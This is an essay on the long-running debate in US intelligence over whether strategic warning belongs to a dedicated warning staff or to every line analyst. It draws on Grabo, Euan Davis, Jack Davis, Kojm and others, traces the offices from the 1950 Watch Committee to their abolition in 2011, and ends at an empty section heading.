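# Dedicated Warning Staffs or Warning as Every Analyst's Duty

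## What warning staffs are and how the dispute began

A warning staff is an office in an intelligence service whose only or main job is to look for serious threats that other analysts may be missing and report them to the country's leaders. The United States had such an office, in one form or another, from 1950 to 2011. At first it watched for a Soviet attack, but from the late 1970s its task widened to almost any foreign event that could seriously harm the country. The alternative, the every-analyst model, has no separate office and makes warning part of the job of the analysts who already follow each country and subject. Intelligence officers have disagreed since the 1950s about which model is better, and the American version of the argument is the best documented.

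### What ordinary analysts do

Most analysts in an intelligence service are line analysts, who work in a regular office, follow one country or subject, and write most of what decision-makers read about it. Their specialties can be narrow. *Warning Intelligence* (1987) draws on Grabo's 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. She noted that in normal times a weapons specialist has little need to follow propaganda, and an expert on diplomacy pays little attention to the other side's military training schedule. In a crisis these specialists have to work together, because troop movements make sense only alongside the political decisions behind them.

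Much of what line analysts write is current intelligence, daily reporting and comment on events as they happen. In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), a history of American reforms in the 1970s, Marchio cites an official 1972 count of 316 current intelligence publications. One interagency daily of the period, the National Intelligence Bulletin, might cover 15 or 20 situations.

As an office publishes on its subject, its judgments settle into an established assessment, which analysts call the "analytic line". This is usually a judgment about what is most likely to happen. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, contrasted it with a "warning mindset", in which the analyst asks what harmful events could happen, even if they are unlikely.

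The two questions can lead analysts to write very different papers from the same evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a neighboring army will attack this month. If the boss asks for the most likely outcome, the analyst will write that no attack is coming, and will be right nine times out of ten. But a leader who could easily move troops out of danger would still want to know about the one-in-ten chance. Grabo gave the example of Pearl Harbor, where she thought commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet if they had been warned in early December 1941 of even a 10 percent chance of a Japanese attack there.

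### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice of a serious threat that comes early enough for leaders to change policy or prepare. Tactical warning is notice of an attack that is under way or about to begin. For example, a report that an enemy is calling up its reservists may give strategic warning, while a radar track of incoming bombers gives tactical warning.

The best-known official definitions come from *National Intelligence Warning*, a 1979 directive signed by Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies. It defined strategic warning as warning about the threat of hostilities against the United States or involving its forces, which could arrive at any time before they began. Tactical warning covered only the interval between the launch of an attack and its arrival at the target. Turner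 also used "warning" more broadly, for the effort to avoid surprise from any foreign event of major importance to American security.

Writers on the subject have never agreed on what counts as strategic warning. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found one definition that puts it six months to two years ahead of the event, and a looser one of "months to years". Other definitions are based on the scale of the threat or the seniority of the person who receives the warning, rather than on time. Grabo offers a more practical test, under which a warning is strategic if it comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures.

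Grabo added that a warning is useless if it exists only in an analyst's mind. The leader must know he has been warned, and must trust the people who warned him enough to act.

### Indicator lists

The basic tool of a warning staff is the indicator list. In the late 1940s, particularly during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, small groups of intelligence officers began listing what a hostile country would be likely to do before it went to war. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a late-1950s article in a CIA journal, distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. An indicator is a major action that the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready for war, and an indication is evidence that it is taking or has taken that action.

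One of the lists in Patton's account was for American embassy staff in Moscow and covered things they might notice on an ordinary day. For example, if the indicator is a late stage of civil defense preparation, the indications might be that some subway stations have closed and fire engines are missing from their usual stations. Either fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they might confirm a suspicion that analysts already had from other sources. The analysts could then use the list to decide what to look for next.

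Patton's colleagues grouped indicators into four stages. The first covered long-range actions, such as building up a military capability, which a country might take without any decision to fight. The second covered general readiness for war, and the third covered alerting and positioning forces for specific attacks. The fourth covered actions that might immediately precede an attack. Later actions were more urgent and costly, so they were stronger evidence of a commitment to war.

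The method's users knew it had limits. Patton wrote that in a local crisis, the forces for a limited attack may already be as ready as they will ever be, and the list cannot show whether the leaders have decided to use them. He also admitted that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory list for missiles. Grabo found political indicators especially hard to use, because a government needs to take few political steps before it attacks and can easily disguise those it does take.

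### Why unlikely threats raise a question of organization

Warning analysts watch for threats that seldom arrive, so they have little to show for their time. In its first two months in 1975, the US Strategic Warning Staff produced two monthly reports but, as Marchio records, had no occasion to issue a formal warning notice. Some colleagues saw warning analysts as outside the mainstream. According to *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981), an internal CIA memo on the staff's future, people fairly often described them as "sitting around waiting for World War III".

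Meanwhile, the demand for daily reporting never stops, and it grows in a crisis. Grabo wrote that current intelligence analysts then have to read everything that arrives, write more assessments, attend more meetings and answer more questions. They don't have time to review reports from earlier weeks, although she thought that slow review was likely to produce the most accurate warnings. Even on a quiet day, the daily report has a deadline and a reader waiting for it, unlike the search for a remote danger.

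A warner also loses some credibility when a warning proves wrong, and a warning can look wrong even when nobody has made a mistake. In the early months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, so warnings that had been valid at the time later seemed false. According to Grabo, these apparent false alarms led to disbelief in the final warning, and the French and the Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

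A successful warning can look false too, because leaders act on it and prevent the event. William Colby, Director of Central Intelligence from 1973 to 1976, called this "not a statistically satisfying effect" in his memoir. Analysts cannot solve the problem by warning of everything, either. Grabo thought that constantly warning of the worst case would destroy the credibility of all warning.

Warning work is rarely urgent and seldom rewarded but occasionally vital, so somebody has to decide who will do it. Patton saw two options. The first was a relentless campaign to teach all intelligence personnel to think about warning, which he compared to a campaign for highway safety or against sin. He worried that it might encourage alarmist reporting. He preferred the second, a small group of officers who would consider information only from the warning point of view and rely on the regular experts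 for depth.

### The American offices

The first permanent American warning body came out of the Korean War. The North Korean attack of June 1950 caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise, and within weeks an interagency committee was meeting weekly to look for signs of further attacks. On 7 December 1950 the agencies agreed that the government should have a single Watch Committee, according to the CIA's *Watch Committee Terms of Reference* (1950). The National Indications Center, a full-time staff that supported the committee, dates from about 1954, the year of the CIA's *Duties and Responsibilities of National Indications Center*.

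Patton described a weekly routine in which the center and the agencies screened incoming reports from Friday to Monday, and the center then sent out a draft agenda. On Tuesday each agency held its own preparatory meeting. On Wednesday morning the committee reviewed the evidence for two to three hours and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. Line analysts commented on the full report on Thursday, and the printed version went out on Friday. In a crisis the members could move much faster, and they occasionally sent a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being called to meet. According to the CIA's *Watchman for All Seasons*, the committee had largely confined itself to the Soviet Union, Communist China and their allies.

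| Office | Dates | Size | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee | 1950–1975 | Senior officers from the major intelligence agencies | Judge each week whether Communist states were preparing to attack | Grabo; Patton |
| National Indications Center | About 1954–1975 | 25 in the late 1950s | Support the committee full time: screen reports, prepare the agenda, draft the weekly report | Patton |
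| Strategic Warning Staff | March 1975–October 1982 | 10 analysts planned in 1975; 12 professionals and 5 clerical staff in January 1981 | Warn of military action by the Soviet Union, its allies, China or North Korea; study ways to improve warning | Marchio; CIA |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning | Post from October 1978, directive of May 1979; to 2011 | Own staff of two professionals in January 1981 | Advise the Director on all warning matters; coordinate warning across the agencies; supervise the Strategic Warning Staff | Director of Central Intelligence; CIA |
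| National Warning Staff | October 1982–2011 | Six professionals proposed in 1981 | Support the National Intelligence Officer for Warning | Marchio; CIA |

Sources differ on some of these dates. The CIA's 1981 memo dates the Strategic Warning Staff to 1974, when officials designed it, but the directive that created it took effect on 3 March 1975. Marchio reports that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished both the warning officer's post and the National Warning Staff in 2011, after a decade in which the focus on terrorism had reduced their role. Marchio bases this on a 2019 history by John Gentry and Joseph Gordon and a 2025 article by Gentry.

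### How the argument took shape

The change of 1975 followed two surprises, the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 and India's nuclear test of May 1974. Officials designing a replacement for the Watch Committee argued over whether a dedicated organization should have the main responsibility for warning, or whether it should stay with the current intelligence offices that already monitored world events. They also argued over what the organization should warn about, using "big-W" for a possible war involving the United States and "small-w" for lesser wars and other important events.

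Colby divided the work along that line, giving the big-W cases to the Strategic Warning Staff and the small-w cases to the National Intelligence Officers, senior officials who each covered a region or subject for all the agencies. The officers used a new kind of paper, the Alert Memorandum, to tell senior officials explicitly that they were being warned.

The settlement did not last long. On 7 June 1976 the CIA's acting deputy director for strategic research proposed relieving the staff of responsibility for strategic warning, arguing that this was a job for the entire intelligence community. Three officers replied within days, including the staff's former director and the head of the CIA's current intelligence office. They wanted to keep a group that looked only at warning indicators and did not also have to produce current intelligence.

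Turner's 1979 directive set out a mixed arrangement, in which line analysts warn and a small staff or senior officer also issues warnings, coordinates the analysts or challenges them. It made all organizations and personnel in the intelligence community responsible for detecting developments that called for a warning. It also formalized the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who could warn the president directly when time was short. In an undated paper, the CIA called the warning officer "the system's mechanic", who worked more on the process of warning than on its substance.

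In January 1981 the Strategic Warning Staff still concentrated on the Soviet Union and China, although 24 of the 31 Alert Memoranda issued since the warning officer's post was created had dealt with other areas. The assistant warning officer recommended replacing the staff with a smaller group that would cover the whole world, and the National Warning Staff of 1982 came close to that design.

The argument continued after these offices were abolished in 2011. Marchio finds that intelligence officers still discuss whether they need a dedicated office if every analyst is responsible for warning, and Proctor lists "Is Every Analyst a Warning Analyst?" among the field's key debates.

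Supporters of a warning staff argue that unlikely dangers get proper attention only from people who have no daily reporting to produce and no established assessment to defend. Those who favor the every-analyst model argue that the best warnings come from the people who know the subject, and that a separate office lets those people think of warning as somebody else's job. The two sides disagree about whether line analysts and their offices can see and report unlikely threats, whether a separate staff makes other analysts warn less, whether leaders listen to such a staff, and whether it can last through long quiet periods and what happens if it closes.

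## The case for a separate warning staff

The fullest argument for a separate warning staff comes from Cynthia Grabo, who worked on one for most of her career. She began specializing in strategic warning in 1949, and researched and wrote for the Watch Committee until it closed in 1975, then for the Strategic Warning Staff. In the early 1970s she drew on this experience to write a classified textbook for analysts and their supervisors. A shorter public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, came out in 2002. Euan Davis's *A Watchman for All Seasons* (1969) makes a briefer and more modest case.

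### Warning asks a different question

Grabo started from what she called the presumption of surprise, that a country planning an attack will usually try to hide its preparations, or at least mislead its enemies about some of them. A warning analyst should therefore consider whether each unusual report could be the first sign of an attack, even in a quiet period, and keep it on file until there is a satisfactory innocent explanation. She described the warning analyst as the devil's advocate of the intelligence agencies, someone who keeps raising a possibility that others have dismissed.

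She also thought that ordinary forecasts look better than they are. An intelligence agency may report every day or week that a country's forces are in their usual places and at low readiness. Such reports are nearly always right, but she thought this was mostly because things are normal about 95 percent of the time. An office with no current information could write the same report and probably be right.

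Euan Davis illustrated the difference with an imaginary crisis in which a large country, Great Frusina, threatens a small neighbor that has a defense pact with the United States. The political analyst thinks Great Frusina's leaders want to distract dissatisfied groups at home. The economic analyst works out how long the country would need to supply an invasion, and the military analyst counts the units on exercise near the border. All three are studying the quarrel between the two countries.

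The warning analyst asks whether the quarrel might be cover for a surprise attack on the United States. That leads to questions the others have no reason to ask, such as how many submarines have left their normal areas and whether museums in Great Frusina's capital are moving their art treasures out of town. The small neighbor has no heavy bombers or missiles that could reach the capital, so the museums would have nothing to fear from a local war.

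The two kinds of analyst may also count the same army differently. Analysts who track foreign military units normally accept that a unit has moved or mobilized only when they have positive evidence about that unit. Grabo thought this standard was too strict for a crisis. If one unit near the border has issued its ammunition, a warning analyst will assume that others probably have too, and will treat the confirmed count as a minimum. By her account, intelligence agencies usually underestimated military buildups, and the Chinese force that gathered in Manchuria before the offensive of November 1950 was probably at least twice as large as most estimates.

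Grabo wrote that experienced warning analysts had often calmed their colleagues down, in reply to the worry that people whose job is to look for an attack will keep finding one. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, some of the officials who had been most surprised became the most worried that Romania would be next. The warning analysts argued against the alarm because there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on the Romanian border.

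Supporters of the every-analyst model agree that somebody should ask what could happen, but they reply that line analysts can ask it too. An editor's note to a paper by Jack Davis (2003), a researcher at the CIA's Kent Center, records the longstanding view of the agency's analytic directorate that "every analyst is a warning analyst" and that sound analytic methods are the best assurance of good warning. Proctor lists a distinct mindset among seven principles of warning, but an analyst in a regular office could learn that mindset.

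### Daily reporting crowds out old evidence

Grabo thought the greatest single justification for a warning office was that its analysts could spend all their time on in-depth research. This mattered because most crises begin long before anyone recognizes them. A report may look unreliable or even ridiculous when it arrives, and make sense only months later when a second report confirms it. An analyst will connect the two only if somebody has kept the first report and has time to go back to it.

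Her preferred tool was a chronology, in which the analyst lists every unusual development, including rumors, by the date it happened, not the date the report came in. Events that seemed unrelated may then turn out to have started at about the same time, which can suggest when a government made its decision. She thought no other method was as useful, but that few analysts prepared chronologies because they took so long.

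The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was one of her main examples. Almost until the United States discovered the missiles, one group of analysts worked on the Soviet Union and Berlin, and another worked largely independently on Latin America. The Soviet government seemed to expect a settlement over Berlin that year, and in September it announced an extraordinary increase in the combat readiness of its forces. Analysts saw only afterward that the announcement had probably coincided with the arrival of the first strategic missiles in Cuba. They did much of the research that might have connected these events after the crisis was over.

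More staff time would not have solved every problem. Before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the agencies had much reliable information, but some of the most important items apparently never reached senior officials. Grabo blamed this partly on the volume of reports but thought errors of judgment had probably mattered more.

She was especially worried that current intelligence would absorb warning, because the newest information can be misleading. The signs of an attack often thin out shortly before it begins, since the attacker has already made the most visible preparations. Analysts sometimes said afterward that warning "ran out" ten days or two weeks before the attack. During such a lull a daily publication has little new to report, so both its readers and the analyst who writes it may conclude that the danger is passing.

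Daily publications also omit much of what a warning analyst needs. An item may be too tentative to print, too old to count as news, or too secret for the usual readers. In an extreme case, the regular intelligence publications could not mention the missiles in Cuba between their discovery on 15 October 1962 and President Kennedy's speech a week later. Grabo feared that an intelligence service preoccupied with the latest reports would give long-term research fewer people and less prestige.

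Opponents of a separate staff reply that old evidence is most useful to people who understand it, and that most of those people work in the regular offices. Grabo accepted much of this. She wrote that a specialist on some obscure subject might be the first to recognize that something was wrong, from information that would mean nothing to a current intelligence analyst. An opponent could conclude that the specialists need more time, and that a new office is the wrong way to provide it.

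### Offices defend their established assessments

People tend to accept information that fits what they already believe, and they find it harder to change their minds once they have published an opinion. Grabo called the second problem "pride of previous position." A line analyst who reports that an attack is likely may have to contradict months of the office's work, as well as the supervisor who approved it. A warning staff has no daily forecast of its own to protect, so its supporters expect it to change its assessment sooner.

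Grabo had seen specialists resist evidence of things that had not happened before. In the mid-1950s, a senior specialist on Soviet politics spent weeks resisting the judgment that the Soviet Union was preparing to sell arms to the Middle East, then recorded a formal dissent. The evidence was almost overwhelming, but the Soviet Union had never exported arms outside the communist world, so the specialist believed it never would. In Vietnam, military analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in the South in the winter of 1964–65. Once they had accepted that North Vietnam was sending whole regiments, they seldom needed more than two months to recognize the next one.

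Expertise could make the problem worse. According to Grabo, longtime China specialists were the most resistant to the idea that China would enter the Korean War, and Soviet specialists were the least willing to believe that Moscow would put strategic missiles in Cuba. Both groups knew their subjects well, but their knowledge came from how those governments had behaved before.

Analysts later made a rough estimate of the odds that China would intervene in Korea, using the evidence available in mid-November 1950 and Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising the odds of an event as new evidence comes in. They arrived at odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a major intervention, although many people at the time had been convinced that it would not happen. Grabo believed that the warning analysts who had done the most research would have said perhaps 5 to 1, but this is only her opinion, since nobody tried to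 put a number on the odds in 1950.

An intelligence agency could already register disagreement with a joint judgment by adding a dissenting footnote, but Grabo thought this seldom helped with warning. In her experience, the few people who were right were spread across the agencies and were a minority in each, so no agency dissented on their behalf. A warning staff offers such people another route to senior officials.

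One problem with this evidence is that it comes mostly from failures. When a country is taken by surprise, the majority was wrong almost by definition, and investigators can usually find somebody who was right. It is much harder to count how often a minority predicted an attack and nothing happened. There is no good tally of successful strategic warnings either. According to *Strategic Warning*, a CIA paper, neither the agency's analytic directorate nor its critics keep one.

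People who want to leave warning to the experts can also point out that experts are usually right. Grabo said so herself, and added that they are at least more nearly right than other people. A warning staff that often overruled them would therefore often be wrong.

### A duty shared by everyone has no owner

According to Euan Davis, other current intelligence analysts are supposed to look for signs of attack as one of their duties, but for the warning analyst it is the "sole obligation". If a line analyst skips the search in a busy month, the rest of the work still goes out and the omission may go unnoticed. A warning analyst who neglects it has no other work to show for the month.

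Grabo also wrote that when a new type of evidence appears, there may be no analyst assigned to that kind of problem, and the evidence tends to be set aside. Even when somebody has understood a report, the people who need it may not have seen it. Analysts were "simply appalled" to discover, usually after a crisis had begun, how many officials just above them had never heard the most important facts. She therefore advised warning analysts never to assume that others had all the information or had understood it.

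A similar gap can occur after a warning has gone out. Euan Davis recalled that American planes were still parked wing to wing at Clark Field in the Philippines when the Japanese attacked there, about nine hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. Davis wanted warning analysts to routinely ask whether everyone had received the warning.

Grabo and Euan Davis both compared this routine work to insurance. Grabo thought a weekly warning report gave some assurance that somebody had examined the evidence, even when its only conclusion was that there was no sign of an attack. Davis called the hours spent on this work a reasonably inexpensive insurance policy for the United States.

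Davis gave a fairly modest example of what the policy produced. Several weeks before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the warning system reported that the Soviet Union was militarily ready to intervene if its leaders thought it necessary. The report was true and useful, but it was not a warning that they were likely to do so. Grabo warned against this kind of wording because a busy official who is told that an enemy can attack if it chooses may infer that it has not yet decided, and may even feel reassured.

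In *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), John Gentry and Joseph Gordon updated the argument after the American warning offices had closed. They oppose the every-analyst model by name and illustrate their analysis with historical cases, including postmortems of warning failures. Gordon had been an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service.

Opponents reply that each regular office is already responsible for warning about its own country or subject. They can add that giving the job to one office does not guarantee that it will be done well. The CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) acknowledged that several studies had criticized the Watch Committee and the National Indications Center over the years. Grabo, too, thought it was a mistake to leave warning to a few specialists, since almost any part of an intelligence service might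 someday hold the crucial information.

### Few people are good at warning

Grabo did not think that every capable analyst could do this work. A warning analyst needs a good memory, a skeptical mind, and enough imagination to see possible connections between seemingly unrelated reports. The analyst must also try to see the situation as the other government sees it. She thought many of her colleagues had failed to do this in 1968, when they persuaded themselves that Moscow cared more about good relations with the United States than about its control of Eastern Europe.

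The hardest requirement may be a willingness to reach conclusions earlier than normal standards allow. Good researchers learn to wait until they have checked everything, but if warning analysts wait for all the evidence, their warning will come after the attack. Grabo found that analysts with the most academic training could have the most trouble with this. Some never adjusted, and she said they should not be assigned to warning, although they might do excellent long-term research.

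Grabo put objectivity above all of these qualities, and did not think it depended on intelligence. A brilliant person could be objective about one subject and unable to accept unwelcome evidence about another. When she told a leading government authority on warning that she was writing a book, the authority replied that there was little to write about, because "people just will not believe their indications." Grabo later wrote that temperament and character seemed to be involved as well as intellect. If she was right, training has limits, and a service has to find people who already have the temperament.

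The rarity of warning crises is also a reason to keep warning analysts in one place. Grabo estimated that a real crisis came along perhaps twice a decade. An analyst who follows a single country might see one in a career, or none, while a warning staff would work on all of them and could compare each new crisis with earlier ones.

A permanent staff can also keep files on old crises. For ten years almost nobody asked for the studies of how the Soviet Union had responded to the Hungarian revolt of 1956, but people suddenly wanted them in the summer of 1968, when Soviet forces were gathering around Czechoslovakia. The same thing happened with studies of the 1956 Suez crisis when the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 broke out. Grabo noted that most analysts' own files on an old crisis would have been destroyed by the time anyone needed them again.

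Experience of this kind is easily lost. In the foreword to her 2002 book, James Williams, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called warning "a skill unto itself". He regretted that few of the people who had learned it during the Cold War still worked in intelligence.

Even Euan Davis, a supporter of warning analysis, saw no "peculiar mystique" in the work and described the warning analyst as a current intelligence analyst with different instructions. If that is the only difference, a service could give its line analysts the same instructions. Grabo would not have gone that far, but she wanted all analysts, their supervisors and the officials who read their work to learn how warning is done.

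## The case for making warning every analyst's duty

Grabo wanted every analyst to learn how warning is done, but she also wanted a few people to work on nothing else. Supporters of the every-analyst model agree about the training but see no need for the specialists. They think line analysts can do the job if they are trained for it and have time to look beyond the daily news.

Jack Davis, who had worked for the CIA as an employee or contractor since 1956, defended the analytic directorate's version of this view in two papers. In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002), he argued that using the skills needed to avoid strategic surprise was an everyday duty for all the directorate's analysts, not just specialists. In the second paper, a year later, he recommended that the regular offices do most of the strategic warning.

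### Warning inside ordinary analysis

Under this model, line analysts must do more than make a general promise to be alert. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran, and they rarely examined this assumption because so many of them shared it.

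Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1995, responded by changing how all its analysts were supposed to write. Under his method, which colleagues called linchpin analysis, an analyst names the assumptions a forecast depends on, then lists events that could undo those assumptions and early signs that the forecast needs revision. Readers of a paper on Iraq written this way would have seen that the forecast of peace depended on Iraq's need to recover, and could have asked what would happen if Iraq decided not to wait.

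Davis imagined a friendly government that analysts consider safe because its security forces are loyal. A line analyst using his approach would ask whether the junior officers might refuse an order to put down protests. The analyst would then look for events that could set off a crisis, such as a breakdown in food distribution or a truce between rival opposition leaders, and choose signs to watch, such as the price of rice and the tone of church sermons.

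If line analysts routinely worked like this, they would ask the warning question without help from a separate office. But finding the time is difficult. According to Davis, the CIA's inspector general reported in 1999 that analysts were under pressure to be fast, brief and decisive, and that this discouraged slower methods.

### Line analysts know the subject

The example of the rice and the sermons also shows why supporters of the model value expertise. A rise in the price of rice means little to someone who does not know that junior officers' families depend on it. A newcomer might not know which sermons matter, or might need a translation that loses the change in tone. An analyst who has followed the country for years knows what is normal there and which sources to trust.

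Davis counted the American effort to defuse war preparations by India and Pakistan in the early 1990s as a successful case of strategic warning. He thought the evidence, though inconclusive, was enough for an accomplished analyst to reach a firm judgment. He also argued that warning analysts benefit from sitting close to the other experts on their subject, because they can share databases and contacts. He therefore wanted the CIA to train more analysts in warning without creating new units.

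Expertise also matters after the warning. A leader who believes a foreign government is about to do something dangerous will want to know how to stop it. The answer may depend on that government's internal rivalries or who influences its leader behind the scenes. A warning officer who covers the whole world is unlikely to know these things.

Defenders of warning staffs reply with Grabo's point that experts can be the last to expect something new. Davis accepted that this happens and cited the mistaken American judgment of September 1962 about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Among other things, the analysts did not know how badly informed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was about how serious American warnings against putting missiles there were. Defenders can add that a warning staff need not replace the experts, since Patton's proposed group would have consulted them.

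### Leaders already read their work

Senior officials have little time to read, and a warning has to compete with everything else on their desks. Christopher Kojm chaired the National Intelligence Council, which includes the National Intelligence Officers, from 2009 to 2014. Its best-known papers are National Intelligence Estimates, which give the joint judgment of the intelligence agencies. In *Change and Continuity*, Kojm (2015) recalled that the Estimates' average length had grown from 36 pages in 2006 to 68 in 2009, and that people kept telling him senior policymakers would not read them. A White House official told him the president would read 20 pages on an important topic.

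Supporters of the every-analyst model think it makes sense for warnings to appear in papers that leaders already read, written by people they already know. Davis argued that analysts need to understand how their readers set priorities, debate with colleagues and take bad news. Analysts in the regular offices can learn this through frequent contact with those readers. Kojm found that when National Intelligence Officers regularly supported senior policy meetings, they came to know what policymakers needed and could offer an early judgment when a decision was near.

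A separate office may also have to publish on a schedule, even when it has nothing urgent to report. Davis described a senior policymaker who was indignant at what he saw as a bureaucratic need to issue warnings to meet weekly deadlines and quotas.

A CIA analyst who publishes as Bobby W. made a related complaint about papers that deliberately explore unlikely outcomes. Some agencies had created separate product lines for these papers. In *The Limits of Prediction*, W. (2019) wrote that this encouraged readers to dismiss them, because it suggested that the events were too far-fetched to take seriously. He wanted analysts to cover unlikely but disruptive futures in their regular work again, describing the possible dangers in advance and then reporting the first signs of them.

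His argument is plausible, but he gave no figures on how readers responded to either kind of paper. Line analysts also may not be the people leaders trust most. Proctor pointed out that the officers who brief leaders on intelligence in person usually understand a leader's interests and style better than line analysts or warning specialists do.

Supporters of dedicated warning staffs reply that an office close to leaders may spend its time answering their questions and neglect a threat they have not asked about. Kojm wrote that most of his council's work responded to policymakers' requests or anticipated them, and that it truly initiated only a few of its major papers each year.

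### No small staff can cover every threat

The Watch Committee's staff in the 1950s could study a few communist armies in great detail. That is much harder when the threat could come from almost anywhere.

Before the Cold War ended, the CIA's *Situation Report on Warning* described traditional warning as a military game focused on communist countries. According to the report, analysts now had to consider the world's politics and economy too, which made the task staggeringly complex.

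In 2003 Davis suggested topics ranging from political collapse in Mexico, Pakistan, Egypt or China to catastrophic terrorism, environmental disasters and economic breakdown in Japan. The National Warning Staff was designed in 1981 for six professionals. However good they were, six people could not have known all these subjects well, while the regular offices had specialists on most of them.

The same reasoning fits the strategy that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published in January 2019. Introducing it as director, Coats (2019) said in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by the Honorable Dan Coats* that the country faced its most diverse and complex set of threats ever. He said the strategy should help the agencies detect change and provide critical warning.

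ODNI's *The National Intelligence Strategy of the United States of America* sets seven "mission objectives" for the agencies, and warning is not one of them. Three cover broad kinds of work: strategic intelligence, anticipatory intelligence and support for current operations. The other four cover cyber threats, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and foreign spying and insider threats.

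Warning is part of both strategic and anticipatory intelligence. Strategic intelligence means building a deep understanding of subjects of lasting importance, such as the intentions of a major foreign power, and it includes warning of changes that will affect them. Anticipatory intelligence means looking for new or neglected developments, and it includes spotting emerging issues, working out how they might develop, and giving warning. ODNI told the agencies to remove the cultural, technological and staffing barriers that kept anticipatory intelligence out of their "routine analytic efforts".

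The last instruction is close to the every-analyst model, since it makes the search for neglected threats part of ordinary work. But it also implies that in 2019, eight years after the warning offices closed, the regular offices were not yet doing enough of it. The two objectives describe what the agencies should produce without specifying who should produce it, so an agency could follow them with or without a warning staff.

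Supporters of a warning staff can reply that it does not need to cover everything. It could choose a few dangerous subjects that the regular offices are neglecting, or check which subjects have no analyst at all. Davis thought any warning effort would have to be selective and should favor the threats that could do the most damage over the most likely ones.

### A second office duplicates work and starts quarrels

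Suppose the analysts who cover Russia and a warning staff both write about the same troop movements. If they agree, one of the papers may be unnecessary. If they disagree, officials have to work out which paper represents the intelligence agencies' view, and the two offices may spend their time arguing with each other. The warning staff also needs its own budget, managers and analysts, and those people could have joined the team on Russia.

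Tulsi Gabbard used the argument about duplication in 2025 as Director of National Intelligence. Her office, ODNI, called three specialist centers redundant because other units already followed foreign influence campaigns, weapons proliferation and cyber threats. It planned to move the centers' main functions into existing units and estimated that the changes would save about $46 million a year. These centers were not warning staffs. Gabbard also closed the Strategic Futures Group, whose long-range forecasting was closer to warning, but her office justified that closure by saying the group had neglected its purpose and pushed a partisan agenda.

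Intelligence officials also quarrel over who speaks to policymakers. In 2010 James Clapper, then the new Director of National Intelligence, began appointing a National Intelligence Manager for each region and major subject. According to Kojm, some National Intelligence Officers openly opposed the plan because they feared losing their status and their access to policymakers. The most sensitive question was who would present the agencies' judgments at policy meetings. The managers often let the officers do it but could choose to go themselves, which still caused resentment when Kojm wrote in 2015.

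However, these quarrels arose from a reform meant to unify the agencies, and no warning staff was involved. Closing such a staff would remove only one of many possible sources of conflict.

Defenders of warning staffs also regard some duplication as useful. Bernard Hudson, a former head of counterterrorism at the CIA, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that senior leaders should want a little overlap and competition in intelligence. In the same article, Clapper said that bureaucratic competition was healthy to some extent but could become damaging and wasteful if nobody controlled it. Neither man was discussing warning staffs, but the point applies to such staffs. A second paper on the same troop movements is worth having if it addresses a question that the first office missed.

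### Why the warning post was abolished

The strongest official act in favor of the every-analyst model came in 2011, when Clapper abolished the National Intelligence Officer for Warning and the National Warning Staff. Neither he nor his office seems to have published his reasons.

The accounts that connect the decision to the model come largely from its critics. Proctor reports Gentry and Gordon's claim that the American agencies have relied on the every-analyst model since they lost the warning officer and a separate warning deputy in the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, which serves the country's most senior military officers. Marchio's explanation, the long focus on terrorism, draws on the same two writers. They may be right, but they opposed the change, and their account is not an official explanation.

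Kojm is the best-placed insider to have written about the period, since he chaired the National Intelligence Council when the post disappeared. He does not mention the post, but he describes what Clapper was trying to achieve. On 12 August 2010, three days after taking office, Clapper gave his senior staff a slide presentation devoted to integrating the agencies' work. He wanted one manager to be accountable for everything the agencies did on each region or subject, including collection, analysis, budgets and training.

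An officer responsible for warning about every region would have fitted awkwardly into this plan. If the manager for East Asia was accountable for all intelligence on East Asia, that presumably included warning. This may be why the post seemed unnecessary, but that is an inference from the design of the reform, not something Kojm says. Clapper also did not mention the post when he explained the purpose of his old office to The Cipher Brief. He talked about getting the agencies to work together.

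Kojm thought the reform had worked well for analysis. His council's total output doubled between 2010 and 2014 while its staff shrank by 6 percent, and its output for senior policy meetings tripled. He credited this partly to the new managers, who had taken over tasks that used to distract the National Intelligence Officers from analysis. But most of the council's publications were now short pieces on tight deadlines, and a count of papers cannot show whether any of them warned of a threat leaders would otherwise have missed.

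### Line analysts may leave warning to the specialists

If an agency has a warning staff, an analyst who sees an odd report may assume that the staff has seen it too. Raising the alarm takes time and may embarrass the analyst's office if nothing happens, so the analyst may be tempted to leave it to the staff. The agency may then have only a handful of people watching for signs of trouble, when it could have thousands.

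Much of the every-analyst model's appeal comes from this worry, because it suggests that a warning staff could do harm even if its own work is good. W. thought separate papers on unlikely events had a similar effect, since both analysts and readers learned to see those events as outside the main story.

Greg Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council until 2017, objected in his endorsement of Gentry and Gordon's book that if every analyst is a warning analyst, then "nobody is a warning analyst". He wanted the agencies to have focal points for warning that would encourage better practice, promote training and test new methods.

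Both arguments start from the fact that people in organizations neglect a job when they think somebody else will do it. Supporters of making warning every analyst's duty expect line analysts to leave it to a warning staff if there is one, while supporters of a dedicated staff expect analysts to leave it to each other if they all share the duty. Neither effect is certain, and only evidence about how analysts behave can show which is larger.

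### Three claims that are easy to confuse

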